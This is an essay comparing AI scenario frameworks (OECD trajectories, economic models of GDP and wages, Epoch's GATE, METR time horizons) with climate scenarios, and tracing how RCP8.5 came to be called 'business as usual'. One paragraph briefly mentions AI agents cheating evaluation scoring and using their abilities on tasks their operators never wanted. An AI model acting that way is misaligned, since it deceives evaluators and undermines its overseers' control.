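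The figures also aged quickly. The paper appeared in February 2026, the same month that METR published its interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower end was already above the 4 hours that Progress Stalls gives for 2030, and the upper end was above the 48 hours in Progress Slows. The uncertainty about one existing model was therefore wider than the gap between these two scenarios. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and the paper allows for a plateau that begins after 2027.

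The indicators are better at showing different kinds of progress. Hobbs and colleagues add eight variants, two for each trajectory. In Digital-Only AI, systems reach level 4 in problem solving but stay at level 2 in physical manipulation. In Simple Robots, they reach level 3 in both, so neither profile is higher on every ability. Reducing each profile to a single number would rank one above the other, and a law firm and a construction company might well disagree with the ranking.

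### From AI paths to GDP and wages

The OECD trajectories describe only what AI can do. Korinek and colleagues calculate how a given AI path would affect the American economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published their paper in September 2026, along with an online tool that lets users set the inputs. Like the climate scenarios, the paper's scenarios have no assigned probabilities.

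Five inputs describe AI, and two more describe how easily people who lose their jobs find new ones. All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 values for reach and use. The paper compares each scenario with an economy that has no AI and grows at 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
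| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
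| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

To a first approximation, AI raises the economy's productivity by the share of work it performs, times the gain on that work, times labour's share of income. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%, of the work. The gain is 0.45 in log terms and labour's share is 0.6, so productivity rises by 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by more because firms also add capital.

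The next step divides the gain between workers and the owners of capital. Automated work needs computers and other equipment. If the economy can add these easily, most of the gain goes to wages. If it can't, the return on capital rises and wages rise less or fall.

The model then moves workers between two groups of occupations. AI affects only the cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers. Demand for labour in all other occupations rises with output and falls as wages there rise. Because the labour force is fixed, any workers these occupations gain must come from the cognitive ones. Cognitive wages adjust slowly, so firms lay people off, and a laid-off software engineer needs time to become an electrician. Unemployment rises by the number of workers the cognitive occupations shed minus the number the other occupations hire.

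In this model, AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, but only because a richer economy spends more on research. Even in the extreme scenario, this adds just 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, which the paper describes as probably a lower bound. Any acceleration from AI improving AI has to be included in the model's inputs.

The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so they are hard to tell apart now. According to the paper, none of them can yet be ruled out.

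The paper's checks on its results matter most for a common metric. Rerunning the extreme scenario with the same AI inputs but different assumptions about how easily the economy adds capital produced average wages in 2030 ranging from 9.2% below the level without AI to 30.1% above it. Varying how quickly cognitive wages adjust produced unemployment rates among cognitive workers ranging from 2.6% to 24%. So even five inputs that completely describe the AI path do not determine whether the average worker gains or loses.

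The three scenarios also change several things at once. From modest to extreme, AI becomes more capable, people use it more, it replaces more workers, and those workers find it harder to change occupation. Comparing the scenarios therefore doesn't show the effect of capability alone. A footnote describes a variant that separates some of these inputs. It keeps the substantial scenario's reach, use and productivity gain, but takes the extreme scenario's values for automation, new tasks and changing occupation, and makes capital scarce. GDP is still 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

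Different inputs can also lead to similar results. In a survey, 10,980 American adults answered questions about AI in 2030, and their answers were run through the model. The median respondent expected more capable AI than the substantial scenario assumes, but also expected much less of it to replace workers. The median result was a GDP 8.6% above the level without AI, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

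The model leaves out advances in robotics, catastrophic risks, politics and financial crises. It also does not account for unemployed people spending less and causing further layoffs. Researchers who study the labour market could use it unchanged, but those who study security or elections would need a different starting point.

### An integrated assessment model for AI

Korinek and colleagues choose the AI path by hand, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates it from investment. The paper calls this three-module model an integrated assessment model (IAM), like those used in climate research.

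The AI development module turns spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The automation module turns effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available. The macroeconomic module calculates output, part of which pays for more AI. A hypothetical planner acting in consumers' interests decides how much to invest at each point in time. The user can adjust assumptions such as how well AI and human work complement each other or how quickly firms can build new capacity.

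Effective compute plays the same role in GATE as forcing does in the climate chain, since one module produces it and the next one uses it. According to the GATE paper, other researchers can attach the development module to their own models of automation or the economy. Two teams with opposite views on unemployment could then use the same AI development path.

There is no instrument for measuring effective compute, as there is for forcing. Its value depends on an estimate of how much algorithms have improved, and GATE acknowledges that it reduces this progress to a single dimension and leaves out the quantity and quality of data. The step from effective compute to automated tasks is also much less certain than the step from forcing to warming. Climate models share the same basic physics, but there is no comparable theory of how much compute it takes to automate an accountant's work. GATE includes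 an optional extension in which investors are unsure how much compute automation requires and learn over time.

GATE also simplifies the labour market by assuming that workers who lose a task to AI either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. Korinek and colleagues model the cases between these extremes, but they don't explain where the AI path comes from. Combining the two models would cover more of the chain than either does alone.

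### Two scenarios from the same start

Suppose two teams write scenarios that begin with the same AI agent, which has a time horizon of two hours. In the first scenario, the horizon doubles every seven months, the trend between 2019 and 2024. After two years, it has doubled about 3.4 times and grown about 11-fold, to 22 hours. In the second, the horizon doubles every four months, close to the 4.3 months estimated for the period since 2023. After two years, it has doubled six times and grown 64-fold, to 128 hours, or about three working weeks.

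"Seven-month" and "four-month" would be practical labels because they are short and put the scenarios in order. A third team could easily add a five-month scenario, which reaches about 56 hours. But the labels leave much about the future unspecified.

One gap is adoption. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI affects half of all tasks and more than doubles productivity where people use it. The simple formula above gives a productivity gain of about 14% if people use it in 60% of cases, but only about 5% if they use it in 20%.

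The labels also don't measure alignment, that is, whether AI systems do what their developers and users intend. METR measures whether an agent can complete an assigned task. It checks for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring and corrects the results, which is sensible for measuring ability but removes some of the evidence about behaviour. An agent that can do three weeks of work would have the same time horizon whether it used that ability on its assigned task or on something its operators never wanted.

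The effect of an AI system also depends heavily on who controls it, unlike the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide. A scenario called "four-month" could be one in which a single government keeps the 128-hour agent secret, a few companies rent it out, or anyone can download it. These differences would matter greatly to a study of cyberattacks or wages.

Climate scenarios also leave social questions open, but climate models can calculate warming without answering them. Most studies of AI's effects require information about adoption and control before they can calculate anything.

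### One metric or several

No single metric is sufficient, but one could still serve as a label, just as each RCP label stood for a large set of data. An AI label could stand for a package that includes horizons in several fields, the cost of running the systems and the number of people with access to them. Readers may, however, mistake the label for the whole scenario, as many did with the RCPs.

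Using many metrics avoids this but makes it harder for teams to choose the same scenario. Nine indicators with five levels each allow 5⁹, or almost two million, different profiles. The OECD paper keeps the number manageable by assuming in its main trajectories that abilities advance at roughly their current relative rates, and treating exceptions as variants.

A small set of measures seems most workable for economic studies. It would include the rate of adoption, the share of AI use that replaces workers, and at least one measure of capability. These can change independently, as the survey answers show, and each has a large effect on the results. Alignment and control have no accepted unit, so scenario writers would have to describe them in words, as the SSP storylines do for politics. Researchers who study robots or security would also need other measures.

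The time horizon is currently the most practical metric for capability, provided that everyone states which version they use. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models when it introduced its new suite, so the same model can have two values. Choices in the analysis also matter, since capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizons by 10 to 15% (METR, 2026). The forcing labels of climate scenarios also became less exact as the science changed, but climate researchers could at least measure the whole range they wrote about. METR trusts its scale only up to 16 hours, so a scenario in which AI does month-long tasks in 2030 lies far outside the range it can reliably measure.

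## How the highest climate pathway came to be called business as usual

Climate researchers labelled each pathway with an exact level of radiative forcing, which does not show how likely the pathway is. For about a decade, many researchers, officials and journalists described RCP8.5, the highest of the four representative concentration pathways, as "business as usual". Some meant a world without climate policy, and others meant the future they expected. Researchers were still arguing about the phrase in 2026, when ScenarioMIP dropped emissions that high from its newest set of scenarios.

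### Four meanings of the phrase

"Business as usual" has at least four meanings, and they lead to different amounts of warming.

| Meaning | Assumption | Published estimate for 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No climate policy | Governments take no measures against climate change | About 7 W/m² and 4°C, the median around 2011 |
| Current policies | Governments keep today's policies and add none | 2.7°C |
| Continued trends | Population, income and technology change as they did in the past | About 6.5 W/m² |
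| Most likely future | Governments and companies do what they will probably do | No agreed figure |

Modellers measure the effect of climate policies by comparing a no-policy baseline with a run in which the same society adopts them. The baseline doesn't have to be likely for this comparison to work.

Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) used the pathway as a baseline without climate policy in *RCP 8.5*, the paper that describes it. The society in their baseline emits about 7,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. Limiting radiative forcing to 6.0 W/m² meant avoiding about 40% of those emissions, and limiting it to 2.6 W/m² meant avoiding 87%. They note that the measures and costs would have been different if they had started from a more sustainable society, such as the one in the SRES B1 scenario.

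Scenarios that assume no new climate policy, called baselines, differ in how much warming they project. Those built on the five SSPs range from 5.0 to 8.5 W/m², according to Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*. Average warming depends on which collection of baselines is used. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, put it at about 3.5°C for those in the IPCC's sixth assessment. They note that this is probably lower than the average for the baselines of 2011, because some of the newer ones already include cheaper clean energy.

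No-policy baselines also become harder to interpret as governments act. When there were few climate policies, a no-policy scenario and a current-policy scenario described much the same world. Now a modeller who removes climate policy has to decide what else to remove. Subsidies in Germany and Japan and heavy investment in China helped make solar power cheap, so a world without climate policy might not have cheap solar panels.

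A current-policy scenario avoids this problem by freezing policies on a stated date. Hausfather's *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* reviewed five years of such estimates and found a median warming of 2.7°C in 2100, with most central estimates between 2.3 and 3.0°C. These estimates go out of date as policies change, so a study from 2021 may miss policies that governments had adopted by 2024.

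In *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, the economist Welch (2024) estimated emissions and forcing if trends continued. Emissions equal population times income per person times emissions per dollar of income. Welch projected all three factors, mostly from their own history, and arrived at about 4,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 and a forcing of about 6.5 W/m². Setting all three to extreme values gave a range of 4.5 to 7.0 W/m².

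A projection that extends past emissions growth depends heavily on which period the modeller chooses. When the RCPs came out, global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous ten years. Nine more decades at that rate would multiply them more than tenfold, far beyond RCP8.5. A trend fitted to the following decade, when growth slowed, would be much flatter.

A forecast of the most likely future may differ from all of these. Hausfather considers emissions below the current-policy level considerably more likely than frozen policies, because governments have kept strengthening their policies for two decades. But 58% of the IPCC authors in a survey he cites saw at least an even chance of 3°C or more of warming by 2100.

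### What RCP8.5 assumes

RCP8.5 describes a crowded world with slow technological progress. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) built it on a 2007 revision of the A2 storyline from SRES. Population passes 10 billion by 2050 and reaches 12 billion by 2100. World output grows to about $250 trillion at 2005 prices, or roughly $20,000 per person, which is well below the median in the scenario literature. Countries trade little energy or technology and depend on their own resources.

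The energy needed per dollar of output falls by only 0.5% a year, half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. At that rate, a dollar of output in 2100 still takes 61% of the energy it took at the start, compared with 37% at 1% a year, and energy demand almost triples.

Fossil fuels meet most of this demand because the modellers assumed alternatives would remain expensive. In the scenario, each doubling of renewable capacity lowers its cost by less than 10%. As conventional oil becomes scarce, companies turn to tar sands and make liquid fuel from coal.

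In the highest pathway, coal use rises almost tenfold by 2100. Later accounts put the increase lower, at 6.5 times in Hausfather's 2019 article and five times in his 2026 article with Peters and Forster. At least part of the difference probably comes from the starting year, since the world burned much more coal in the 2010s than in 2000.

Greenhouse gas emissions triple between 2000 and 2100, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Carbon dioxide from energy accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, and most of the rest comes from farming.

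The scenario does include other environmental policies. Riahi and colleagues assumed that governments would carry out existing and planned air pollution laws and tighten them as incomes rose. Sulphur dioxide emissions fall by about 25% between 2000 and 2030. Nuclear and biomass plants provide much of the electricity after 2050, so the supply is less dirty than the scenario's reputation suggests.

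The organisers of the RCPs chose RCP8.5 as a high case. Its forcing in 2100 was near the 90th percentile of published no-policy scenarios, although about 40 scenarios reached a similar level. The other three RCPs used middling assumptions about population and economic growth.

A scenario at the 90th percentile of the published scenarios does not have a 10% chance of being exceeded. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains that modellers did not design those scenarios to be equally likely. If ten teams publish variants of the same coal-heavy future, the percentiles change without that future becoming any more or less likely.

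Riahi and colleagues themselves used the phrase "business as usual" twice, describing RCP8.5 as "a relatively conservative business as usual case" and, in their conclusions, as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Both times they compared it with the rest of the scenario literature, so a careful reader could have understood it as one high baseline among many. In 2019 Riahi told Hausfather that their paper should have been clearer about what the phrase meant.

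Detlef van Vuuren, who led the overview of the RCPs, told Hausfather that RCP8.5 "was never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario". That goes a little too far, because the IIASA team's 2011 paper presented it as one version of business as usual, though not as the most likely one.

### How it became the default

IS92 and SRES had offered several no-policy scenarios, so users could see how widely such futures differed. The RCPs included only one, RCP8.5. The other three came from model runs with climate policy, even though many no-policy scenarios in the literature ended near 6.0 W/m². Researchers who wanted a no-policy scenario therefore chose RCP8.5, although Moss and colleagues had warned against using it as a reference.

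The SSPs would have given researchers more choice, but they came out in 2017, about five years later than planned. By then, "business as usual" was already a common label for RCP8.5. Hausfather estimates that hundreds of papers used it after the IPCC's fifth assessment. Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, told Hausfather that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers still understood why the RCPs and SSPs existed. Climate modellers could download the pathways and run them without reading the energy research behind them.

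Impact studies often paired RCP8.5 with RCP4.5. Welch cites a prominent study of climate and mortality that combined both pathways with SSP2, SSP3 and SSP4. The IAM teams had managed to reach 8.5 W/m² only in SSP5, so the study's high-emission cases combined a climate with societies that would not have produced it in those models.

The fourth US National Climate Assessment, published in 2017 and 2018, used the same two pathways as its higher and lower scenarios. Readers could easily take the difference between them as the benefit of climate policy, although the pathways also assume different societies. Journalists also called RCP8.5 "business as usual", usually without the "high-emission" that Riahi and colleagues had put in front of the phrase.

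The same habit continued with the next set of scenarios. According to Gavin Schmidt, banks and consultants treated CMIP6 projections as predictions, and adaptation planners often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely.

The highest pathway came to be called business as usual partly because a very warm future seemed quite likely when the RCPs appeared. In the late 2000s, many researchers expected 4 or 5°C of warming by 2100 without new policy. Some thought the baseline scenarios were too low. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who later became a leading critic of RCP8.5, co-wrote a 2008 article arguing that they assumed too much spontaneous progress away from fossil fuels.

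### Why researchers had good reasons to run it

Much of the research that used RCP8.5 didn't depend on the scenario being likely. Natural variability, such as a run of unusually wet years, is roughly the same size in every scenario, while the effect of greenhouse gases grows with forcing. That effect is therefore easier to detect in a high-forcing scenario. If the effect is twice as large and variability stays the same, researchers need only about a quarter as many model runs to detect it with the same confidence.

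High scenarios also show how the climate behaves at temperatures that lower ones don't reach by 2100. Schmidt says that when the IPCC sorted results by level of warming, enough models reached 3 and 4°C only under SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Scientific American quotes Bob Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, calling RCP8.5 "very useful" because researchers want to know how models simulate a world 5°C warmer.

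Ice-sheet modellers had a further reason to use RCP8.5. They used RCP2.6 and RCP8.5 to bracket the possibilities, and even under RCP8.5, none of their models showed Greenland's ice melting as fast as observers had measured. If a model responds too weakly, an exaggerated forcing may give a more realistic result.

Researchers also wanted to compare new results with old ones. RCP8.5 resembled the A2 and A1FI scenarios in SRES, and CMIP6 kept a pathway at 8.5 W/m². Switching to another scenario would have made it harder to tell whether a result had changed because of the model or because of the emissions.

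The spacing of the RCPs left few alternatives to RCP8.5. A typical no-policy scenario reached about 7 W/m², but no RCP fell between 6.0 and 8.5. Although RCP6.0 was nearer, CMIP5 included only RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 in its core future runs and left RCP6.0 optional. CMIP6 filled the gap with SSP3-7.0, which is near the middle of the SSP baselines.

The choice of pathway makes little difference to studies of the next two decades. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a climate service at the University of Victoria in Canada, notes that the projected climates do not differ much until near mid-century.

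### The dispute over likelihood

Critics first challenged RCP8.5 over its coal use. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the pathway. Pielke has since put the amount required at five times proven reserves, in a text that a reader quotes in the comments on Schmidt's article.

Reserves are the deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, so they can grow when prices rise, and a scenario can exceed today's reserves without being impossible. Riahi and colleagues had relied on this for oil and gas. They acknowledged that RCP8.5 used unconventional fuels well beyond present reserves, but kept within the upper estimates of what might be extractable in theory. However, the high prices needed to open new deposits would also encourage buyers to switch to other energy sources, which became much cheaper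 than the modellers had assumed. Coal use has also been roughly flat since 2013.

In January 2020, Hausfather and Peters extended the argument from coal to the whole pathway in a comment in the journal *Nature*. They wrote that current policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 5°C in the worst case. They rated SSP5-8.5 "highly unlikely". They called SSP3-7.0 "unlikely" because it would require governments to reverse some current policies. For a more plausible path to 2040, they pointed to projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and scenarios.

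Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, replied that RCP8.5 was within 1% of total historical emissions since 2005. They compared cumulative emissions because warming depends on the accumulated total. To extend the record, they used IEA projections and added emissions from industry and land use. RCP8.5 was the closest match for 2030. For 2050, the totals fell between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. Schwalm and colleagues preferred RCP8.5 because the IEA figures leave out carbon that warming releases from soils and forests.

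Hausfather and Peters answered that this result depended on land use. Schwalm and colleagues had assumed that emissions from deforestation and other land-use change would rise, while the RCPs and SSPs assume they will decline. The available estimates of these emissions are also very uncertain. Hausfather and Peters calculated that total emissions under current and stated policies would be closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 than to RCP8.5 in both 2030 and 2050. Schwalm and colleagues replied that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak as projected, and that RCP8.5 was also the closest match to the carbon dioxide measured in the air.

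The match with past emissions is weak evidence of where emissions will go. Suppose a scenario has emissions growing by 2% a year for 15 years, while real emissions grow by 3% a year for seven years and then level off. Cumulative emissions over the 15 years differ by only about 0.5%, but in the final year real emissions are 9% below the scenario and no longer rising. Because the RCPs separate slowly, 15 years of data also can't show whether coal use will multiply later in the century. Schwalm and colleagues make a better case for using RCP8.5 up to 2050 than for their claim that its emissions in 2100 are "still highly plausible".

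Estimates of RCP8.5's probability varied widely. Energy experts in one survey gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy. A 2018 study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus gave a 35% chance that emissions would exceed RCP8.5 by the end of the century, and Schwalm and colleagues cited it in their defence of the pathway. The study was mainly about uncertainty in long-run economic growth, and faster growth generally means more emissions. Hausfather cites later work suggesting that the high scenarios assume too much growth. The two estimates also measure different things, since only the survey's is explicitly limited to futures without climate policy.

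Even van Vuuren, who had helped build the RCPs, said in 2019 that RCP8.5 had become less likely since 2011, because of new climate policies and the falling cost of solar and wind power, but was still not implausible. In 2022 the IPCC's working group on mitigation said that high-end scenarios had become "considerably less likely" but that it could not rule them out. It added that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 were not typical business-as-usual projections and were useful only as high-risk cases.

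### The dispute over usefulness

Many defenders of RCP8.5 accept that its emissions are unlikely. The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* argues that the scenario remains important for modelling future impacts, particularly at local scales. Schwalm and colleagues argued that scenarios are planning tools that should help people prepare for a range of outcomes, and that nobody can check them against emissions that haven't happened yet.

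The main scientific argument for keeping a very high scenario is that lower emissions could still lead to extreme warming. When researchers ran climate models on the emissions behind RCP8.5 instead of its fixed concentrations, carbon dioxide levels were 44 ppm higher on average, which raised the forcing by about 0.25 W/m², to 8.75 W/m².

The same effect occurs in lower scenarios. At the high end of published estimates, the emissions of RCP4.5 could produce the carbon dioxide concentrations of RCP6.0. This is a large increase, but those concentrations are still far below those of RCP8.5. The climate may also warm more than expected for a given forcing. The upper warming estimates in Hausfather's review of current-policy scenarios have a median of 3.7°C, and some exceed 4°C.

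These are good reasons to study a world that is 4 or 5°C warmer, but they don't make RCP8.5's society, with 12 billion people and heavy coal use, any more likely. A city planning its flood defences might reasonably use the climate from RCP8.5 as a severe test, but an economist who also used its population and income figures would need a separate justification.

The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium suggests that emergency planners may value RCP8.5 because they prepare for unlikely disasters, while government and industry planners may prefer a scenario closer to the expected future. It concludes that "high-emissions scenario" is a reasonable name for RCP8.5 and that the pathway remains useful for planning up to mid-century.

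Hausfather and Peters were more concerned about how people would react to the label. If readers think 5°C is the probable outcome, they may give up, or overestimate what it would cost to avoid it. They also argued that scenarios without even rough probabilities leave users to make up their own. Welch similarly complains that, because the IPCC doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, someone could claim that a one-in-a-billion scenario deserves as much attention as one with a 50% chance.

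In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), climate scientist Michael Mann feared the opposite reaction and objected to replacing the usual range of 3 to 5°C with a single figure of 3°C. He noted that an opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal* had already used an earlier piece by Hausfather to dismiss the need for rapid emission cuts. Emissions data can't show whether an alarming label discourages people more than a milder one reassures them.

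There was less disagreement about the wording itself. Schmidt, writing on RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, was happy to drop "business as usual", as an IPCC report had already suggested, but didn't think the change was "very substantive". He is right in the case of a modeller who uses RCP8.5 to get a strong signal, but the wording matters a great deal to a bank that takes the label as a forecast.

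### The charge of a failure of research integrity

In 2021 Pielke and Ritchie argued more broadly that climate researchers had for years treated an extreme scenario as the likely result of having no climate policy, and had compared it with pathways that described different societies. Their most serious charge was that the field had not corrected these errors, which they considered a failure of scientific integrity.

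Pielke accepts some uses of RCP8.5, and wrote in his 2026 reply to Schmidt that extreme scenarios have "plenty of legitimate scientific uses". Schmidt admits that banks and adaptation planners misused the projections, but he rejects the accusation of misconduct and particularly objects to counting how often papers mention RCP8.5. His objection to the counts is fair, because they include papers that used the scenario only as a stress test. Hausfather's rougher figure of hundreds of papers is more relevant, since it refers to those that called the scenario business as usual.

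The history of the label suggests carelessness more than dishonesty, because the phrase came from the team that built the scenario and the RCP set offered no other no-policy pathway. Guided Civic Revival's *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* describes the replacement of RCP8.5 as science updating as it should, but agrees with the critics that the replacement took too long and that researchers made too many false claims along the way.

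The slow correction is harder to excuse after 2019, by which time Riahi and van Vuuren had both publicly rejected the common reading of RCP8.5 as business as usual. Researchers who needed detailed climate data still had only the scenarios already run on the large models, and Schmidt says updating these seems to take a decade. But they could have dropped the business-as-usual label without waiting for new model runs.

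## How climate scientists judged the highest pathway implausible

On 7 April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the CMIP7 scenarios, which excluded the highest emission levels used in CMIP6. They wrote in a single sentence that these levels, represented by SSP5-8.5, "have become implausible". Their reasons were trends in the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent course of emissions. They did not calculate a probability for SSP5-8.5. For support, they cited the comment that Hausfather and Peters had published in *Nature* six years earlier.

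*Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) shows that emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s but have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade. That record can't rule out a coal boom after 2050, so the judgement that RCP8.5 is implausible rests mostly on cost and policy. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are now so cheap that demand for that much coal seems unlikely.

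### What counts as plausible

ScenarioMIP considers a scenario plausible if its likelihood is "non-negligible", but does not define that threshold numerically. The 5% chance that surveyed energy experts gave RCP8.5 could therefore make it either plausible or implausible.

The designers also judged different parts of the range on different grounds. They judged the low scenarios by how fast industry can cut emissions and how much carbon dioxide it can remove from the air. For the medium ones, they had to decide what counts as a current policy. For the high ones, they assumed that warming does no damage to society. High might look less plausible with damage included, because governments that saw harvests fail might bring back the climate policies they had dropped.

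The IAM teams had instructions to make the High scenario "as high as plausible" and the Very Low scenario "as low as plausible", so Van Vuuren and colleagues expect both to be less likely than the scenarios between them. They leave any finer ranking to later research and concede that the real future could fall outside the whole set.

Hausfather and Peters had wanted at least rough probabilities, which the designers left out as too subjective. But calling a pathway "implausible" is also a judgement of probability, only a coarser one. It is easier to agree on, but a city planning its flood defences can't use it to decide how much weight to give High compared with Medium. Such a verdict also makes a gradual change look sudden. SSP5-8.5 and its predecessor had been getting less likely for about fifteen years, but the verdict came in one paper, and many readers took it for a reversal.

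### The seven scenarios

The table combines the emissions data that ScenarioMIP released in September with warming estimates that Hausfather made with FaIR for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Emissions are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide and are net, so a negative figure means people remove more than they emit.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Emissions in 2100 | Total, 2024–2100 | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
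|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | About the same as High to mid-century, then net zero by 2100 | −1 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies of 2025 stay in force | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then net zero by 2100 | −9 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | −9 | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
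| Low-to-Negative | About 1.5°C in 2100 after a larger overshoot | −25 | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | About 1.5°C in 2100 after the smallest plausible overshoot | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

High-to-Low and Medium reach almost the same temperature in 2100, although by then High-to-Low has stopped adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and Medium still emits 34 billion tonnes a year. Warming depends mainly on cumulative emissions, which are similar in the two scenarios. After 2100, continued large removals in High-to-Low bring warming back towards 1.5°C by 2300, while Medium passes 3°C around 2110 and has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150.

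SSP5-8.5 had emissions of about 126 billion tonnes in 2100 and roughly 7,600 billion tonnes in total from 2024, twice the total in High. But warming continues after 2100 under High too, with about a 60% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 and a 20% chance of exceeding 5°C.

The bottom of the range has moved up. In SSP1-1.9, the lowest CMIP6 scenario, emissions fall rapidly from 2020, which did not happen. Its emissions after 2023 total about 110 billion tonnes, compared with 310 billion in Very Low. Warming in Very Low peaks at around 1.8°C in mid-century, with roughly a 90% chance of exceeding 1.5°C.

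The low scenarios also raise questions of plausibility. In Low-to-Negative, people remove 2,360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150, about 60 years of today's emissions. They store some 1,750 billion tonnes of this underground, more than the 1,460 billion that one study considers a prudent limit. The study's range extends to 2,710 billion, so the scenario isn't impossible. Still, a sceptic could fairly ask why a plausible scenario can include this much growth in an industry that barely exists today but not in coal. One reason is that governments have adopted the 1.5°C goal, and researchers want to know what returning to it would involve.

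### Rollback, frozen policies and the missing baseline

Modellers produced the high emissions of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 by leaving out climate policy. For High, they started from a world that already has climate policies and assumed that governments would abandon them. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest this could happen if voters turn against the energy transition because of wind farms near their homes, lost jobs in fossil fuel industries or worries about energy security. They also suggest that shortages of the materials for solar panels and batteries, or barriers to trading those materials, might stop prices from falling.

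Even with all of this, High stays far below SSP5-8.5. Hausfather's explanation is that cheap clean energy and the plateau in coal use would outlast a rollback of policy. The gap is probably better evidence against SSP5-8.5 than the one-sentence verdict, since the IAM teams were looking for the highest emissions they could defend. But it still comes from models whose builders chose what to consider defensible.

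The Medium scenario includes only policies that governments are officially implementing. It leaves out Paris Agreement pledges and net-zero targets unless a policy backs them up, so countries in the scenario collectively miss their 2030 pledges. The modellers assume that governments extend policies that have an end date. Technology and policies in other areas can continue to develop.

This makes the Medium scenario a benchmark. It would hold as a forecast only if governments neither strengthened nor weakened their climate policies for 75 years, and Hausfather notes that the United States has weakened its own under President Trump.

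It will be hard to keep the benchmark separate from a forecast. Van Vuuren told FactCheck.org, for *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026), that the world is roughly following the medium scenario. He was describing where present policies lead, which is consistent with his paper's warning that Medium is not the "most likely" future. But few newspaper readers would notice the distinction. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), Pielke has already proposed using the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium as the equivalent of a baseline.

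All seven scenarios include some climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the others. Pielke repeats the point and expects some users to ignore it. Researchers will instead measure the costs and benefits of new policies against Medium. This suits a government deciding what to do next, because it can compare a new measure with existing policies.

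The new set of scenarios doesn't help researchers work out what climate policy has achieved so far, because it lacks a scenario in which governments never acted. Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage others to produce such counterfactual scenarios separately.

### April placeholders and final figures

The curves in the April paper were illustrative placeholders, though ScenarioMIP expected the final IAM runs to be roughly consistent with them. It barred anyone from discussing the new data in the press or on social media before September, so the public argument in May relied on the placeholder curves.

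In July, Pielke compared the two versions using a public data archive. In the April version of High, burning fossil fuels released 4,349 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. In the final version it released 3,438 billion, 21% less. For Medium, the total fell 18%, from 3,098 to 2,528 billion. These totals are lower than those in the table because they leave out emissions from land use.

The revision also brought High's emissions closer to what proven fossil fuel reserves could produce. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite an estimate that burning all of those reserves would release 2,866 billion tonnes. The April version of High exceeded this by about 50%, and the final version exceeds it by 20%. Both are well below estimates for total resources, which include undiscovered deposits and those that cost too much to extract today. ScenarioMIP therefore did not rule out a scenario just because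 it exceeded reserves, which was the critics' objection to coal use in RCP8.5.

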